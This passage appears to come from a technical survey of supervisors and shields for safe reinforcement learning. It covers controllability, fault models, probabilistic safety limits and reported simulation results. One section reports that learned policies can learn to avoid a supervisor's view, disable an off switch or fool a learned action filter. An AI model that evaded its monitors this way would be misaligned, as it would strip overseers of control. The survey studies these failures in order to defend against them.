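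Supervisors that only disable events cannot compensate this way, because the remaining motors have to actively push against the runaway one. The discrete theory gets something similar only from forcing. Even with compensation, detection has to be fast. Suppose the controller is holding the three-motor carriage still when the runaway motor flips from full reverse to full forward. Until the controller reacts half a second later, its correction and the runaway motor push the same way at a combined 2 metres per second. The carriage moves a metre in that time, which is harmless on an empty rail but dangerous if someone is standing half a metre away.

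### Faults that the model leaves out

Paoli and colleagues include only the "most likely faults" in their component models. Their pump example includes a main valve that can stick closed, but not a pump that keeps running after the command to stop or a pressure sensor that always reports normal pressure. If that sensor failed and the valve then stuck, the diagnoser would detect neither fault, and the supervisor would start the pump against a closed valve. The proof of safe controllability would still be correct, because it assumes a working pressure sensor.

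If the model includes every conceivable fault, the supervisor may lose every controllable event at any time and cannot guarantee any restriction. Even twenty switches that can each stick give 190 pairs of stuck switches and more than a million combinations in all. The engineer has to decide which combinations to leave out, and that decision requires evidence about how the components fail, which the theory does not supply.

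Backup components make the decision harder. Suppose two switches in series control the buffer's machine, and the supervisor always operates both together. If the model allows at most one switch to stick, "start" remains controllable and the supervisor can prevent every overflow without detecting the fault.

But the machine still responds to every command when one switch is stuck, so the fault goes unnoticed. The plant could run for months on its last working switch unless someone tests the two separately. A single power surge could also weld both sets of contacts at once. The model would need one extra event to represent the surge, and the algorithm would then delete the initial state again.

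## Worst case or probability in the training of a policy

The designer of a supervisor can either include a possible fault in the model, so that the supervisor must be ready for it at every moment, or leave it out, so that the supervisor ignores it. A Markov decision process allows something in between, because the modeller can give the fault a probability and let the learner weigh it against reward. Raman and colleagues argue that this stops working once the fault appears in the safety rule. They are right that the model must then record the fault, but a model with probabilities can do that too.

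### Two robots and a breakdown

In the example factory, robot R1 carries workpieces to a buffer that holds one at a time, and robot R2 carries them from the buffer to a processing station. R2 can break down and someone can repair it, but the supervisor controls neither event. R1 may deliver only to an empty buffer, and each robot must deliver a workpiece within five steps of picking it up.

R1 may pick up an item while the buffer is full, assuming that R2 will empty it at the next step. If R2 breaks down instead, R1 can deliver on time only if R2 is repaired soon enough. Raman and colleagues conclude that the rules fail the controllability condition and that the largest enforceable part would let R1 pick up an item only when the buffer is empty. They sketch this answer without deriving it, and it seems too permissive. R2 has the same five-step limit and could break down while carrying an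 item, so a worst-case supervisor could never let R2 pick anything up.

### What the state has to remember

A Markov decision process can lose information that a rule needs. Suppose a robot stops either because its motor has failed or because a wheel has caught on a kerb, and the model represents both cases as the same state, "stuck". Nobody can then check a rule that forbids driving on after a motor failure but allows it after catching a kerb. Splitting the state in two solves this. More generally, a modeller can run the rule's automaton alongside the environment and include the automaton's current state in the state of the decision process, so that breaking the rule means reaching a forbidden state.

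*Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (Movaghar, 2025) gives a construction that also keeps the events explicit. Before each event, the controller assigns a response to every event that could happen next. Once the modeller supplies a probability law for the events, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are these sets of responses.

If the state includes the rule's memory, a worst-case analysis and requiring safety with probability one give the same safe states in any finite model. To see why, suppose an opponent chooses among all outcomes that have positive probability. The deletion algorithm first deletes the forbidden states, then in each round deletes every state in which each available action could lead to a deleted state. Let p be the smallest positive probability in the model.

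- From a state deleted in round n, every policy has a chance of at least pⁿ of breaking the rule within n steps. Each action has a chance of at least p of leading to a state deleted in an earlier round, and the same argument applies there.
- From a state that survives, a policy can always choose an action whose possible outcomes all survive, so it never has to break the rule.

If p is one in a million and n is 3, the bound is 10⁻¹⁸, which is negligible in practice but not zero. The safe set therefore depends only on which transitions are possible. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines an action as safe if all its possible outcomes lie in the largest set of states that some policy can stay in forever. It uses the sizes of the probabilities only to average the reward.

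The equivalence holds only if every uncontrollable event has a positive probability wherever it can happen. The policy must also be able to act at the same moments in both models, because a policy that always moves first can force events. Under these conditions, it is too strong to claim that probabilities cannot represent an event in a safety rule.

### Where the two treatments differ

The sizes of the probabilities matter when the learner may trade safety for reward. Suppose a shortcut gives a robot one extra unit of reward per step and carries a 0.001 chance of a collision per step. A learner that maximises expected reward will take the shortcut if the penalty for a collision is less than 1,000 units. A worst-case supervisor forbids the shortcut whatever the penalty, as long as a safe route exists.

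If no safe route exists and every action carries the 0.001 chance of a collision, the worst-case calculation deletes every state and gives no guidance. The chance of at least one collision is about 10 per cent over 100 steps and about 63 per cent over 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To keep it below 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, the chance per step would have to be below about one in 100,000. A worst-case analysis cannot distinguish a policy that meets this limit from one that does not, because both can collide.

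A learner that estimates probabilities by counting assigns zero probability to any event it has not observed, so even a worst-case calculation on the learned model ignores that event. But 3,000 steps could pass without a collision even if the true rate were about 0.001 per step, which would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision in the next 1,000 steps. An engineer who lists the events by hand can include a stuck switch without knowing how often switches stick, but can also forget an event.

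The treatments also differ on tasks that wait for a repair. Suppose work can't continue until someone repairs R2, and the chance of a repair is 0.1 per step. The chance of still waiting after 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about one in 38,000, and it approaches zero as the wait gets longer, so the repair eventually comes with probability one. In the worst-case treatment, an opponent could withhold the repair forever, so no strategy can guarantee that the work resumes.

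In a finite model, the nonblocking property guarantees completion with probability one if the policy always gives every enabled action at least a fixed positive probability. A policy that has stopped exploring may choose "wait" forever, even after the repair.

With a deadline, the probabilistic treatment has no advantage over the worst-case treatment here. If R1 has picked up an item and depends on the repair, its five-step rule fails under both, since the chance that no repair comes within five steps is 0.9⁵, about 59 per cent.

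### Q-learning with a supervisor

Raman and colleagues build the supervisor into Q-learning, a standard training method that keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a). Each number estimates the discounted reward that follows if the learner takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. In the supervised version, the rule's automaton has an extra state that marks a violation. A second small automaton, a reward machine, sets the reward according to how far the task has progressed. The learner keeps a separate table for every combination of automaton states, so the same position in a building can have different values depending on what has happened before.

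Each step of training then works as follows:

1. The supervisor removes every action that would take the rule's automaton into the violation state.
2. The learner picks one of the remaining actions. Usually this is the one with the highest Q, but with a small probability ε it picks at random in order to explore.
3. The environment carries out the action and moves to a new state s′.
4. The reward machine moves and produces the reward r, and the rule's automaton moves too.
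5. The learner updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, Q′ is the table for the new automaton states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ that the supervisor allows in s′.

The restriction on the maximum is easy to miss because it is in the explanation after the pseudocode, not in the formula. It matters because the learner never tries a forbidden action, so the action's entry in the table keeps its initial value. Suppose that value is 0, each step has a reward of −10, γ is 0.9, and the best allowed action in s′ has a value of −50. The correct target for the update is −10 + 0.9 × (−50) = −55. If the maximum included the forbidden action, the target would be −10, and the learner would head for s′ because of an action it can never take there.

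The pseudocode also moves the rule's automaton only after an action the learner has chosen. An implementation must also move it after each uncontrollable event, or the automaton's state will no longer match what has happened. In the test problem, a robot that carries three items can accidentally drop the first. It must then immediately put down the other two and pick up all three again in order. After the drop, the supervisor allows only one action at each of the next five steps, which in effect forces the whole sequence.

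### Why the last step is too late

The supervisor in this algorithm looks one step ahead. It removes an action only if that action itself breaks the rule, so the rule must already meet the controllability condition, as Raman and colleagues assume it does.

In the one-place buffer example, a one-step check against the original rule would never block anything, because the only event that causes an overflow is "finish", which the supervisor cannot disable. The learner could start the machine with the buffer full, and the buffer would overflow if "finish" came before "remove". Under the stricter rule that the deletion algorithm produces, "start" with a full buffer is itself a violation, so the same one-step check blocks it.

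In general, if the rule meets the condition, the one-step check acts as the supervisor built in the proof of the controllability theorem, so no violation can occur. If it does not, the check still permits every allowed string, so a learner that explores will eventually reach one that an uncontrollable event can turn into a violation.

Looking one step ahead can fail even when the environment is deterministic. A car that approaches a cliff too fast may reach a point where every action leads over the edge, which leaves the supervisor no safe action to offer. *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) proposes a check that only looks up whether the chosen action is on a list of unsafe ones, and limits its analysis to deterministic environments. The check doesn't need to predict the next state, but someone still has to plan ahead, because the list must include driving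 too fast well before the cliff.

### Shields before and after the choice

A shield does this planning in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build one from two automata, one expressing the safety rule and the other coarsely describing everything the environment might do. Together they define a safety game, and the shield allows an action only if every next observation that the description permits leaves the game in a winning state.

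One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep its position for at least three seconds after each switch. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could enter before it may close again. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since up to 3 could leave during the three seconds after it closes. Neither limit appears in the rule. The learner can save energy at the levels between them.

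A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose freely, then replaces the action if it is unsafe. This also works with a finished policy that can't be retrained. The policy can instead submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

If the shield replaces an action during training, the designer must decide what reward the learner records for the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss using either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, an unsafe proposal may look as good as a safe one. Even a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

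The shield needs no probabilities, so its guarantee still holds if a component wears and an event becomes ten times more frequent. The guarantee covers every run, including the first attempts of an untrained policy. The shield also blocks no more than necessary. For any action it blocks, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the description and all observations so far, and in which the action creates a positive chance of a violation whatever the policy does later. These advantages matter most when the harm is catastrophic and a safe course of action exists.

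The guarantee ends if the environment does something the shield's model excludes. The shield then wins the game by default, because no shield could be designed to handle behaviour outside its model.

### Limits on the probability of harm

If harm is unavoidable, or preventing it would reduce performance too much, a designer can instead limit its probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that keep a learner safe "with high probability". The method computes the risk of each decision in the part of the model that matters for safety.

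A common version of the shield compares each action with the safest one available. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of eventual harm that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q(s, a) the lowest still achievable after action a. The shield allows a if δQ(s, a) ≤ V(s) for a chosen δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk. If a completely safe option exists, V(s) is 0 and the shield again blocks every action that makes some risk unavoidable.

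Such a shield does not limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. The policy can choose to take a 10 per cent risk at each of the first two stages, and the third carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. Taking one optional risk raises the lowest achievable probability of harm from 10 to 19 per cent, which is less than double, so the shield allows it at both stages. A policy that takes both optional risks has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. If the limit is 20 per cent, the shield must record whether the policy took the first risk.

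Memory does not solve the whole problem. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into room A or room B. In each room, one action is harmless and another certainly causes harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one room meets the limit. If a shield allows the harmful action in both rooms, a policy that takes it in both is certain to cause harm. If the shield blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. The shield observes only the room the robot is in, so its decision cannot depend on what the policy would have done in the other.

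Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that both guarantees the limit and leaves every acceptable policy alone. With a limit of 0, the ordinary worst-case shield does both. The conflict arises because two acceptable policies can combine into an unacceptable one, which resembles the failure of unions under partial observation. As in that case, there are still shields that cannot be relaxed further without breaking the limit, but there are usually several, and none is best.

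Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the best case for probability limits. They add to the state a safety budget, the probability of harm that the policy may still incur. With each action, the policy also chooses a budget for every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, may not exceed the current budget, and each budget must be at least the smallest risk achievable in its state.

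In the coin example, the policy starts with a budget of 0.5. It could assign 1 to room A and 0 to room B, which makes the harmful action available only in A. This assignment gives the shield the missing information about what the policy would do in the room it did not enter. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in the enlarged model that bases its choice on the current state and budget respects the limit during and after training. By computing the smallest achievable risks accurately enough, the designer can bring the best such policy as close as desired to the best policy that meets the limit in the original model. With a limit of 0, their shield is almost the same as the worst-case one.

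All this assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety. Brorholt and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the designer knows which transitions are possible. That would be enough to build a shield if the permitted probability of harm were 0. For a higher limit they need the probabilities, which they estimate while the policy trains, so they have to decide how often to recompute the shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from a learned model that allows for uncertainty about the probabilities. With high confidence, this shield is safe on the true model. Its user accepts both the permitted probability of harm and the chance that the learned model is wrong.

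### Limits on expected harm

A third approach gives each harmful event a severity score and limits the expected total. It suits harms that are frequent, minor and additive, such as wear on a gripper or scratches on a floor. No robot avoids these harms entirely, so a worst-case rule would forbid all movement. A limit on the probability of at least one scratch would also be unhelpful, because it would treat one scratch and fifty alike. Many training methods work with expected totals and need no model of the environment, which is a large practical advantage.

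A limit on the expected number of accidents also limits the probability of an accident. If a policy causes 0.01 accidents per run on average, at most one run in a hundred contains an accident. The two measures diverge as risk accumulates. If each step has a 0.001 chance of an accident, a run of 1,000 steps has one expected accident but a 63 per cent chance of at least one, because some runs contain several.

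Oh and colleagues object that such limits still permit rare catastrophes in individual runs. If a scratch counts as 1 and a collision with a person as 1,000, a limit of 1 per run allows a scratch in every run or a collision in one run out of a thousand. Discounting can hide even more risk. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 0.001 chance of harm at every step gives an expected discounted cost of only 0.1, although harm is eventually certain. A limit of exactly 0 removes both problems and restores the worst-case rule.

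### What supervision does to the best policy

Whether a supervisor lowers the reward a policy can reach depends on the policy chosen for comparison. Oh and colleagues compare with the best policy that never breaks the rule. Their filter changes an action only if it could take the system out of the largest safe set. If training starts inside that set and the probabilities and rewards do not change over time, a learning method that converges without the filter also converges with it. With the same filter in place, the policy it finds earns as much in the long run as the best safe policy.

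The proof relies on the filter turning every proposal into a safe action and passing every safe action unchanged. The filtered learner can therefore do exactly what a safe policy can do. A stricter filter would remove some safe behaviour, possibly including the best, which is a practical reason to compute the largest enforceable part of a rule rather than any safe part. Filters for complex robots are often neural approximations, to which the theorem does not apply.

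*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* sets a harder standard, that learning under a rule should still reach the policy that would be best without it. The paper assumes a known, deterministic environment. The supervisor preserves this optimal policy if the rule "covers" the plant, meaning that for every state and action, some permitted history leads to that state and allows that action there.

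For example, suppose a robot must cross a grid of four by four squares from the top left to the bottom right and may never move right twice in a row. If it reaches a square by moving right, it may not move right again from there, but it may if it reaches the same square by going down, right and up. The rule covers the grid, so the learner can try every action in every square and learn its true value. If the robot may instead move right only immediately after moving down, it can never move right in the top row, so the rule does not cover the grid.

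The paper also presents this condition as necessary, but only because it defines preservation as the ability to try every action in every state. A supervisor that permanently blocks one useless action violates the condition without affecting the best policy. Conversely, a rule that covers the plant may lead the learner to a policy that breaks the rule. The learner learns the values of the problem without the rule, so its final policy may move right twice in a row if the supervisor is off.

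### How a policy adapts to interference

A learner may also find ways around its supervisor. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the behavior that different training methods produce when the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose. Its model covers both supervisors and damaged actuators.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a long route of eight steps or a short one of four. On the short route, it must pass a gate where a supervisor replaces "forward" with "wait" nine times out of ten. The robot spends ten steps at the gate on average, so the short route takes about 13 steps.

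A method that directly searches for the policy with the highest total reward, such as an evolution strategy, will settle on the long route. Q-learning will choose the short one because it estimates the value of "forward" from the steps on which the robot actually moved forward, and assumes that the robot can take the best action at every later step. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning finds the policy that would be best if nobody ever changed its actions.

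Sarsa, a related method, updates its estimates with the value of the next action rather than that of the best action. If the designer uses the next action that the policy chose, Sarsa ignores interference just as Q-learning does. If the designer uses the action that the robot executed, the estimates include the effects of interference, and the policy can learn to avoid them.

Ignoring interference is often desirable in a supervised system, because a policy that responds to interference may learn to stay where a supervisor cannot observe it, or to disable an off switch. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which a policy learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter. But a policy trained with Q-learning will not learn to protect its own actuators. If driving through water damages a motor, so that later commands have the wrong effect, Q-learning still assigns the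 wet route the value it would have if every command worked.

The supervised version of Q-learning takes account of its supervisor, because its maximum covers only allowed actions, so it will favour routes on which the supervisor blocks less. This is harmless if the restrictions follow from a fixed automaton that the robot cannot influence. If they depended on a camera, a route out of the camera's view would also score well.

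A policy trained without a filter has the opposite problem when it runs with one. It may keep proposing the same unsafe action while the filter keeps overriding it, which makes the system oscillate. Oh and colleagues call this "chattering" and avoid it by keeping the filter on during training.

### Choosing only among actions proved safe

Some recent work removes the need to correct the policy while it runs. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) let a policy choose among a fixed set of controllers for a four-rotor drone. Each action selects the settings a conventional controller uses to steer the drone towards its hover position. If every controller keeps the drone inside the same safe set, any sequence of choices is safe, including the random choices of an untrained policy.

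The requirement is stricter than a shield's, because every action must be safe in every safe state. In the buffer example, "start" would not qualify, since it is unsafe when the buffer is full. The designer would have to build the safety check into the action by replacing "start" with a small controller such as "start if the buffer is empty, otherwise wait".

Tsai and colleagues do not quite prove that their controllers meet this requirement. For each vector of settings k, they construct a function V(z) = zᵀP(k)z of the tracking error z, where the matrix P(k) depends on the settings. They show that the drone stays inside a region V(z) ≤ ρ as long as the settings do not change. But a different k gives a different matrix and region, so when the policy switches controllers, the drone may be inside the old region but outside the new one. Rapid switching can also make a system unstable even if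 each controller is stable on its own.

A single matrix that worked for all the settings would prove that switching between them is safe. Without one, the evidence comes from simulation, where the drone stayed within its limits in 40 runs with each of four policies, including one that chose its settings at random.

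## Simulation experiments with supervised and shielded learning

Tsai and colleagues relied on simulated drone flights because their proof had a gap. Most other methods for supervising a learned policy already have a proof that no run will break the rule, so counting violations in a simulator mainly checks whether the code matches the theorem. Simulation can also measure things the theorems don't cover, such as how much reward a policy loses under a supervisor and how fast it learns. How well either kind of result applies to a real system depends on whether the simulated uncontrollable events behave like the real ones.

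### A robot that can drop an item

Raman and colleagues tested their supervised version of Q-learning on a robot that moves around a grid. The robot must collect items 1, 2 and 3 in that order and return to its starting square in as few steps as possible. It may not make a U-turn, defined as two left or two right turns in a row. The one uncontrollable event is the accidental drop of item 1, which can happen only while the robot carries all three items. The supervisor's model includes the drop and the five recovery steps that must follow it.

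The robot loses 10 points per step at first, 8 after it picks up the first item, 6 after the second and 1 after the third. If it collects the items in the wrong order, it loses 20 points on every later step. Training lasted 500,000 episodes of at most 60 steps. The robot initially explored at random on a quarter of its steps, and Raman and colleagues reduced this share by 5 per cent every 10,000 episodes, to 1.9 per cent at the end. At that point the robot completed the task about 95 per cent of the time. Once they switched exploration off, it completed the task optimally every time, so the failures came from random moves, not from a flaw in what it had learned.

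Raman and colleagues do not report a comparison without the supervisor, so the experiment cannot show whether supervision slowed learning or reduced the reward. They also do not report the probability of a drop, the number of violations or how many times they repeated the training. If drops were rare, the final 100 per cent may include very few recoveries.

The task is also an easy case for the theory, because a drop does not break the rule by itself and the supervisor can always enforce the recovery by restricting the robot's own actions. In the same paper's two-robot factory, the rules as written fail the controllability condition, so a supervisor would have to enforce stricter ones. Raman and colleagues did not simulate that factory.

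### Learning speed and the price in reward

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues compared policies trained with and without a shield in grid worlds, a car driving around a block, the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank described earlier. In one grid world, a second agent circles the centre and the robot must not hit it. In the tank, the outflow varies. The policy controls neither the second agent nor the outflow, but the shield's model includes both, and that model was exact for the grid worlds.

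In the grid worlds, only the unshielded robots collected penalties for breaking the rules. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface, without changing the score. In the water tank experiment, the shielded and unshielded learners all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Alshiekh and colleagues present these results mostly as learning curves, which do not give a rate of violations.

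The faster learning may come partly from extra updates, as well as from avoiding accidents. When the shield corrects an unsafe choice in the grid worlds, the learner updates its estimates for at least two actions at once, while an unshielded learner updates only one. If the shielded learner submitted a ranking of three actions, it can update up to four. In the grid world with the second agent, it found the shortest path only if it ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected actions.

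The shields also had better information than a shield on a real system might have. In *Seaquest*, the policy learned from images of the screen, but the shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A supervisor on a real vehicle would have to measure or estimate such quantities. The car's shield needed only an indication of which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. This was enough because the car moves 3 pixels and can turn 7.5 degrees per step, which gives it a turning radius of about 23 pixels.

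*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of crashes and how much a cautious model reduces performance. In one task, a train must stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. A train at speed v that slows at rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. If the brakes slow the train at rate B and a downhill slope reduces that rate by at most F, a fixed shield must use a braking rate of B − F everywhere, even on level track.

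The adaptive shield measures the slope during the journey. If the slope's effect can change by at most k per metre and is measured as y at one point, it is at most y + kd at a distance of d metres. The measurements are noisy, so the shield averages several and adds a safety margin. Each estimate uses up part of a safety budget, the permitted probability of ever crashing.

A learned policy decides when to spend the budget. Averaging a few measurements at a time worked better on irregular tracks with accurate sensors, while large batches worked better on smooth tracks with noisy sensors. The policy receives information about which measurements are available but not their values, since it could otherwise select those that happened to look favourable and invalidate the statistics.

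In the other tasks, a train repeatedly crosses the same hill, a robot with a lamp must find a bridge across a river at night, and an aircraft must avoid an intruder. The intruder may follow the same collision-avoidance rules or behave like an adversary. The table gives average results, and higher returns are better.

| Task | Return without shield | Return with adaptive shield | Return with fixed shield | Crashes without shield, training | Crashes without shield, testing |
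|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
| Train, smooth tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot and bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft and intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

No shielded policy crashed in training or testing. The fixed shield lowered the return considerably, and in the bridge task it made learning impossible because the robot could never find out where it was safe to cross. In the other four rows, the adaptive shield recovered between about half and 95 per cent of the return that the fixed shield lost. It added at most 15 per cent to the training time.

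The crashes without a shield show that the tasks were dangerous. The theorem predicts the absence of crashes with a shield. In every task except the first, the safety budget was one in ten million per episode. Training lasted 400,000 steps, so even if every episode had lasted a single step, the chance of any crash during training would have been at most 4 per cent. A crash with the shield would therefore probably have revealed a programming error or a false assumption.

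On irregular tracks, the unshielded train earned more reward than the shielded one and did not crash in testing. But testing lasted 10,000 steps, which may be as few as 100 journeys for each trained policy, so the tests could easily have missed a crash rate of one in several hundred journeys.

### Counting the cost of a rejected action

The shields above reject an unsafe action before it happens. In *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026) study a supervisor that evaluates each action by its result. Their robot drives to a goal, and a number V measures how much of the task remains. If an action of the learned policy does not reduce V enough, a conventional recovery controller takes over. By then the rejected action may already have increased V, which the paper calls a debt. If the policy resumes too early,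 V could increase with each switch between the two controllers, and the robot might never reach the goal.

The remedy is to require the recovery controller to reduce V by more than any rejected action can increase it. Let Δ be the largest possible increase, δ the required reduction and Bⱼ the value of V at the start of recovery number j. Then

Bⱼ₊₁ ≤ Bⱼ − (δ − Δ),

because the recovery removes at least δ, the accepted actions that follow reduce V further, and the next rejected action adds at most Δ. Since V cannot be negative, there can be at most 1 + V_max/(δ − Δ) recoveries, where V_max is the largest possible value of V. If V_max is 100, Δ is 3 and δ is 5, that makes 51. If δ is only 2, each cycle could leave the robot one unit worse off, and the cycles could continue forever.

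The uncontrollable part of the model is a disturbance to the robot's acceleration, such as wheel slip. The proof requires that this disturbance stay within a known bound and that the robot's state be measured exactly. Heydari Shahna and colleagues did not verify the theorem's conditions for the robots they tested, so their experiments show how the supervisor behaves, but the guarantee does not cover them.

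Each version of the system ran for 20 simulated episodes, with the same starting positions and disturbances. The robot reached the goal in all 20 with the debt rule and in 18 without it. The other two runs ended without an accident when the supervisor found no permitted way to continue. This is weak evidence for the rule, because if the rule made no difference and two episodes differed by chance, both would favour the same version half the time. The learned policy also reached the goal in all 20 episodes without a supervisor.

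The rule had a clearer effect on switching. Control returned to the learned policy 796 times without the rule (about 40 per episode) and 320 times with it (16 per episode). In 742 of the 796 cases, the recovery had not yet repaid the debt, but 18 of the 20 episodes still succeeded. The endless switching that the rule is meant to prevent is therefore possible in theory but was not the usual outcome in these runs. The runs also provide little evidence about physical safety, since the supervisor rejected actions only for making too little progress relative to their cost.

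Another version never returned control to the learned policy after a rejection and failed in all 20 episodes. Heydari Shahna and colleagues do not treat this as evidence for returning control, because the version's own stopping rule ended every run.

They then tried the supervisor on a real 6,000-kilogram robot, in 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground. The supervisor checked the policy every 50 milliseconds and started eight recoveries, all of which ended with control returning to the policy. With only eight recoveries, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

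### Repairing the policy before it runs

A designer can also correct a learned policy in advance, so that no supervisor needs to override it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers that divide the possible states into cells and assign one action to each. Its program, ReachECO, computes step by step a set that contains every state the system could reach. If this set includes an unsafe state, the program searches backwards for a step at which a different action would have avoided it, then changes the action in the relevant cells.

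ReachECO resembles the deletion algorithm for supervisors because, as it searches, it also marks as unsafe the states from which no available action can prevent harm. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller.

In the main test, a car follows another and must not hit it. The controller cannot influence the car in front, which is modelled as driving at constant speed. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers and checked them from starting positions that cover about 96 per cent of the relevant region in which braking can still prevent a collision. After repair, all five passed a check that covers unlimited time, and their average reward had risen from 2,434 to 3,861.

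The repair took 19 seconds on average when the program was given only the fact that a collision is unsafe, and 2 seconds when it was also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable. It changed about 13 per cent of the controller's actions in the first case and 8 per cent in the second. Retraining the same type of controller on examples of its failures also produced controllers that passed, but changed 97 per cent of the actions. Continuing reinforcement learning for 200,000 steps, using only the definition of a collision, produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

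ReachECO also repaired three controllers for a docking task. In the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Such small changes are an advantage over retraining, which can introduce new failures in states where the old policy was safe. But all the systems tested have few dimensions, and Kresse and colleagues describe larger systems as the most important remaining challenge.

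### What a thousand clean runs can show

In a third task, a simulated car completed 1,000 test runs without any unsafe behaviour, but the verification program could not confirm that it was safe and found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed the possible violation in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, several of which the test runs had almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues suggest that either the runs missed a rare danger or the program found one that does not exist, because it is designed to overestimate the set of reachable states.

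The 1,000 runs cannot settle the question, because they show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such runs are unsafe.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) makes this kind of statistical statement the goal of training. Its method trains a policy without a shield, then tests it on random scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances that the policy cannot control. If a scenario leads to a violation or to less reward than promised, the method adds it to the training set and trains again. It stops when enough scenarios in a row have succeeded to conclude, with 99 per cent confidence, that at most 1 per cent would fail. In practice this took well over 1,000 scenarios.

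Curcio and colleagues first applied the safety part of this test to 25 published policies that other researchers had trained with standard methods for four simulated walking robots. Only 6 passed. A single fall is enough to fail, so a policy that fails may still fall very rarely. Even so, the result shows that a high average reward is weak evidence of safety.

Curcio and colleagues then trained policies for six robots with a speed limit, although the reward encouraged the robots to move fast. Their policies passed the test on all six. Eight established methods for safe reinforcement learning had been tried on the same tasks, and only two of their 48 average results showed no violations. Those methods aim to keep violations below a threshold rather than eliminate them. In the two cases without violations, the established method's average reward was slightly higher than the minimum that Curcio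 and colleagues guarantee.

The guarantee requires a great deal of computing. The policy for the humanoid, the most difficult robot, took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 10,900 core-hours. The standard methods took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics processor. The humanoid policy's guaranteed minimum reward was 12,240, higher than the average reward of any method in the comparison. For another robot, Ant, the guaranteed minimum was 6,505, well below the best average of 10,133.

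Random disturbances lowered the guaranteed reward further. With noise of about 1 per cent in the sensors and motors, it fell by 10 per cent for the humanoid and by 27 per cent for a two-legged walker. These policies had trained with the same noise used in the test, so the figures measure the reward lost by preparing for a known disturbance, not the effect of an unexpected one.

### When the model is wrong

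Alshiekh et al. and Feng et al. used simulators that fitted the assumptions of their shields, so their results do not measure how violations rise when the uncontrollable events differ from the model. Some simple calculations are still possible from the shields' rules.

The water tank's shield lets the valve open at levels up to 93 litres. If the true inflow could reach 3 litres per second instead of 2, up to 9 litres could flow in before the valve may close again, and the level could reach 102 litres in a tank that holds 100.

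How often this happened would depend on the policy. A policy that kept the tank half full would never overflow it, so even a long simulation would not reveal the mistake. A policy that saved energy by keeping the tank as full as the shield allowed could overflow it repeatedly. If the reward is highest near the shield's limit, training can turn a small error in the model into a frequent violation.

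Suppose the train's brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second squared, and the model assumes that a slope reduces this by at most 0.2. At 30 metres per second, the shield then reserves 562.5 metres for stopping. If the slope actually reduces braking by 0.3, the train needs about 643 metres and can overrun by about 80 metres. Measuring the slope would not correct the mistake, because the adaptive shield uses a new estimate only if it is lower than the current limit.

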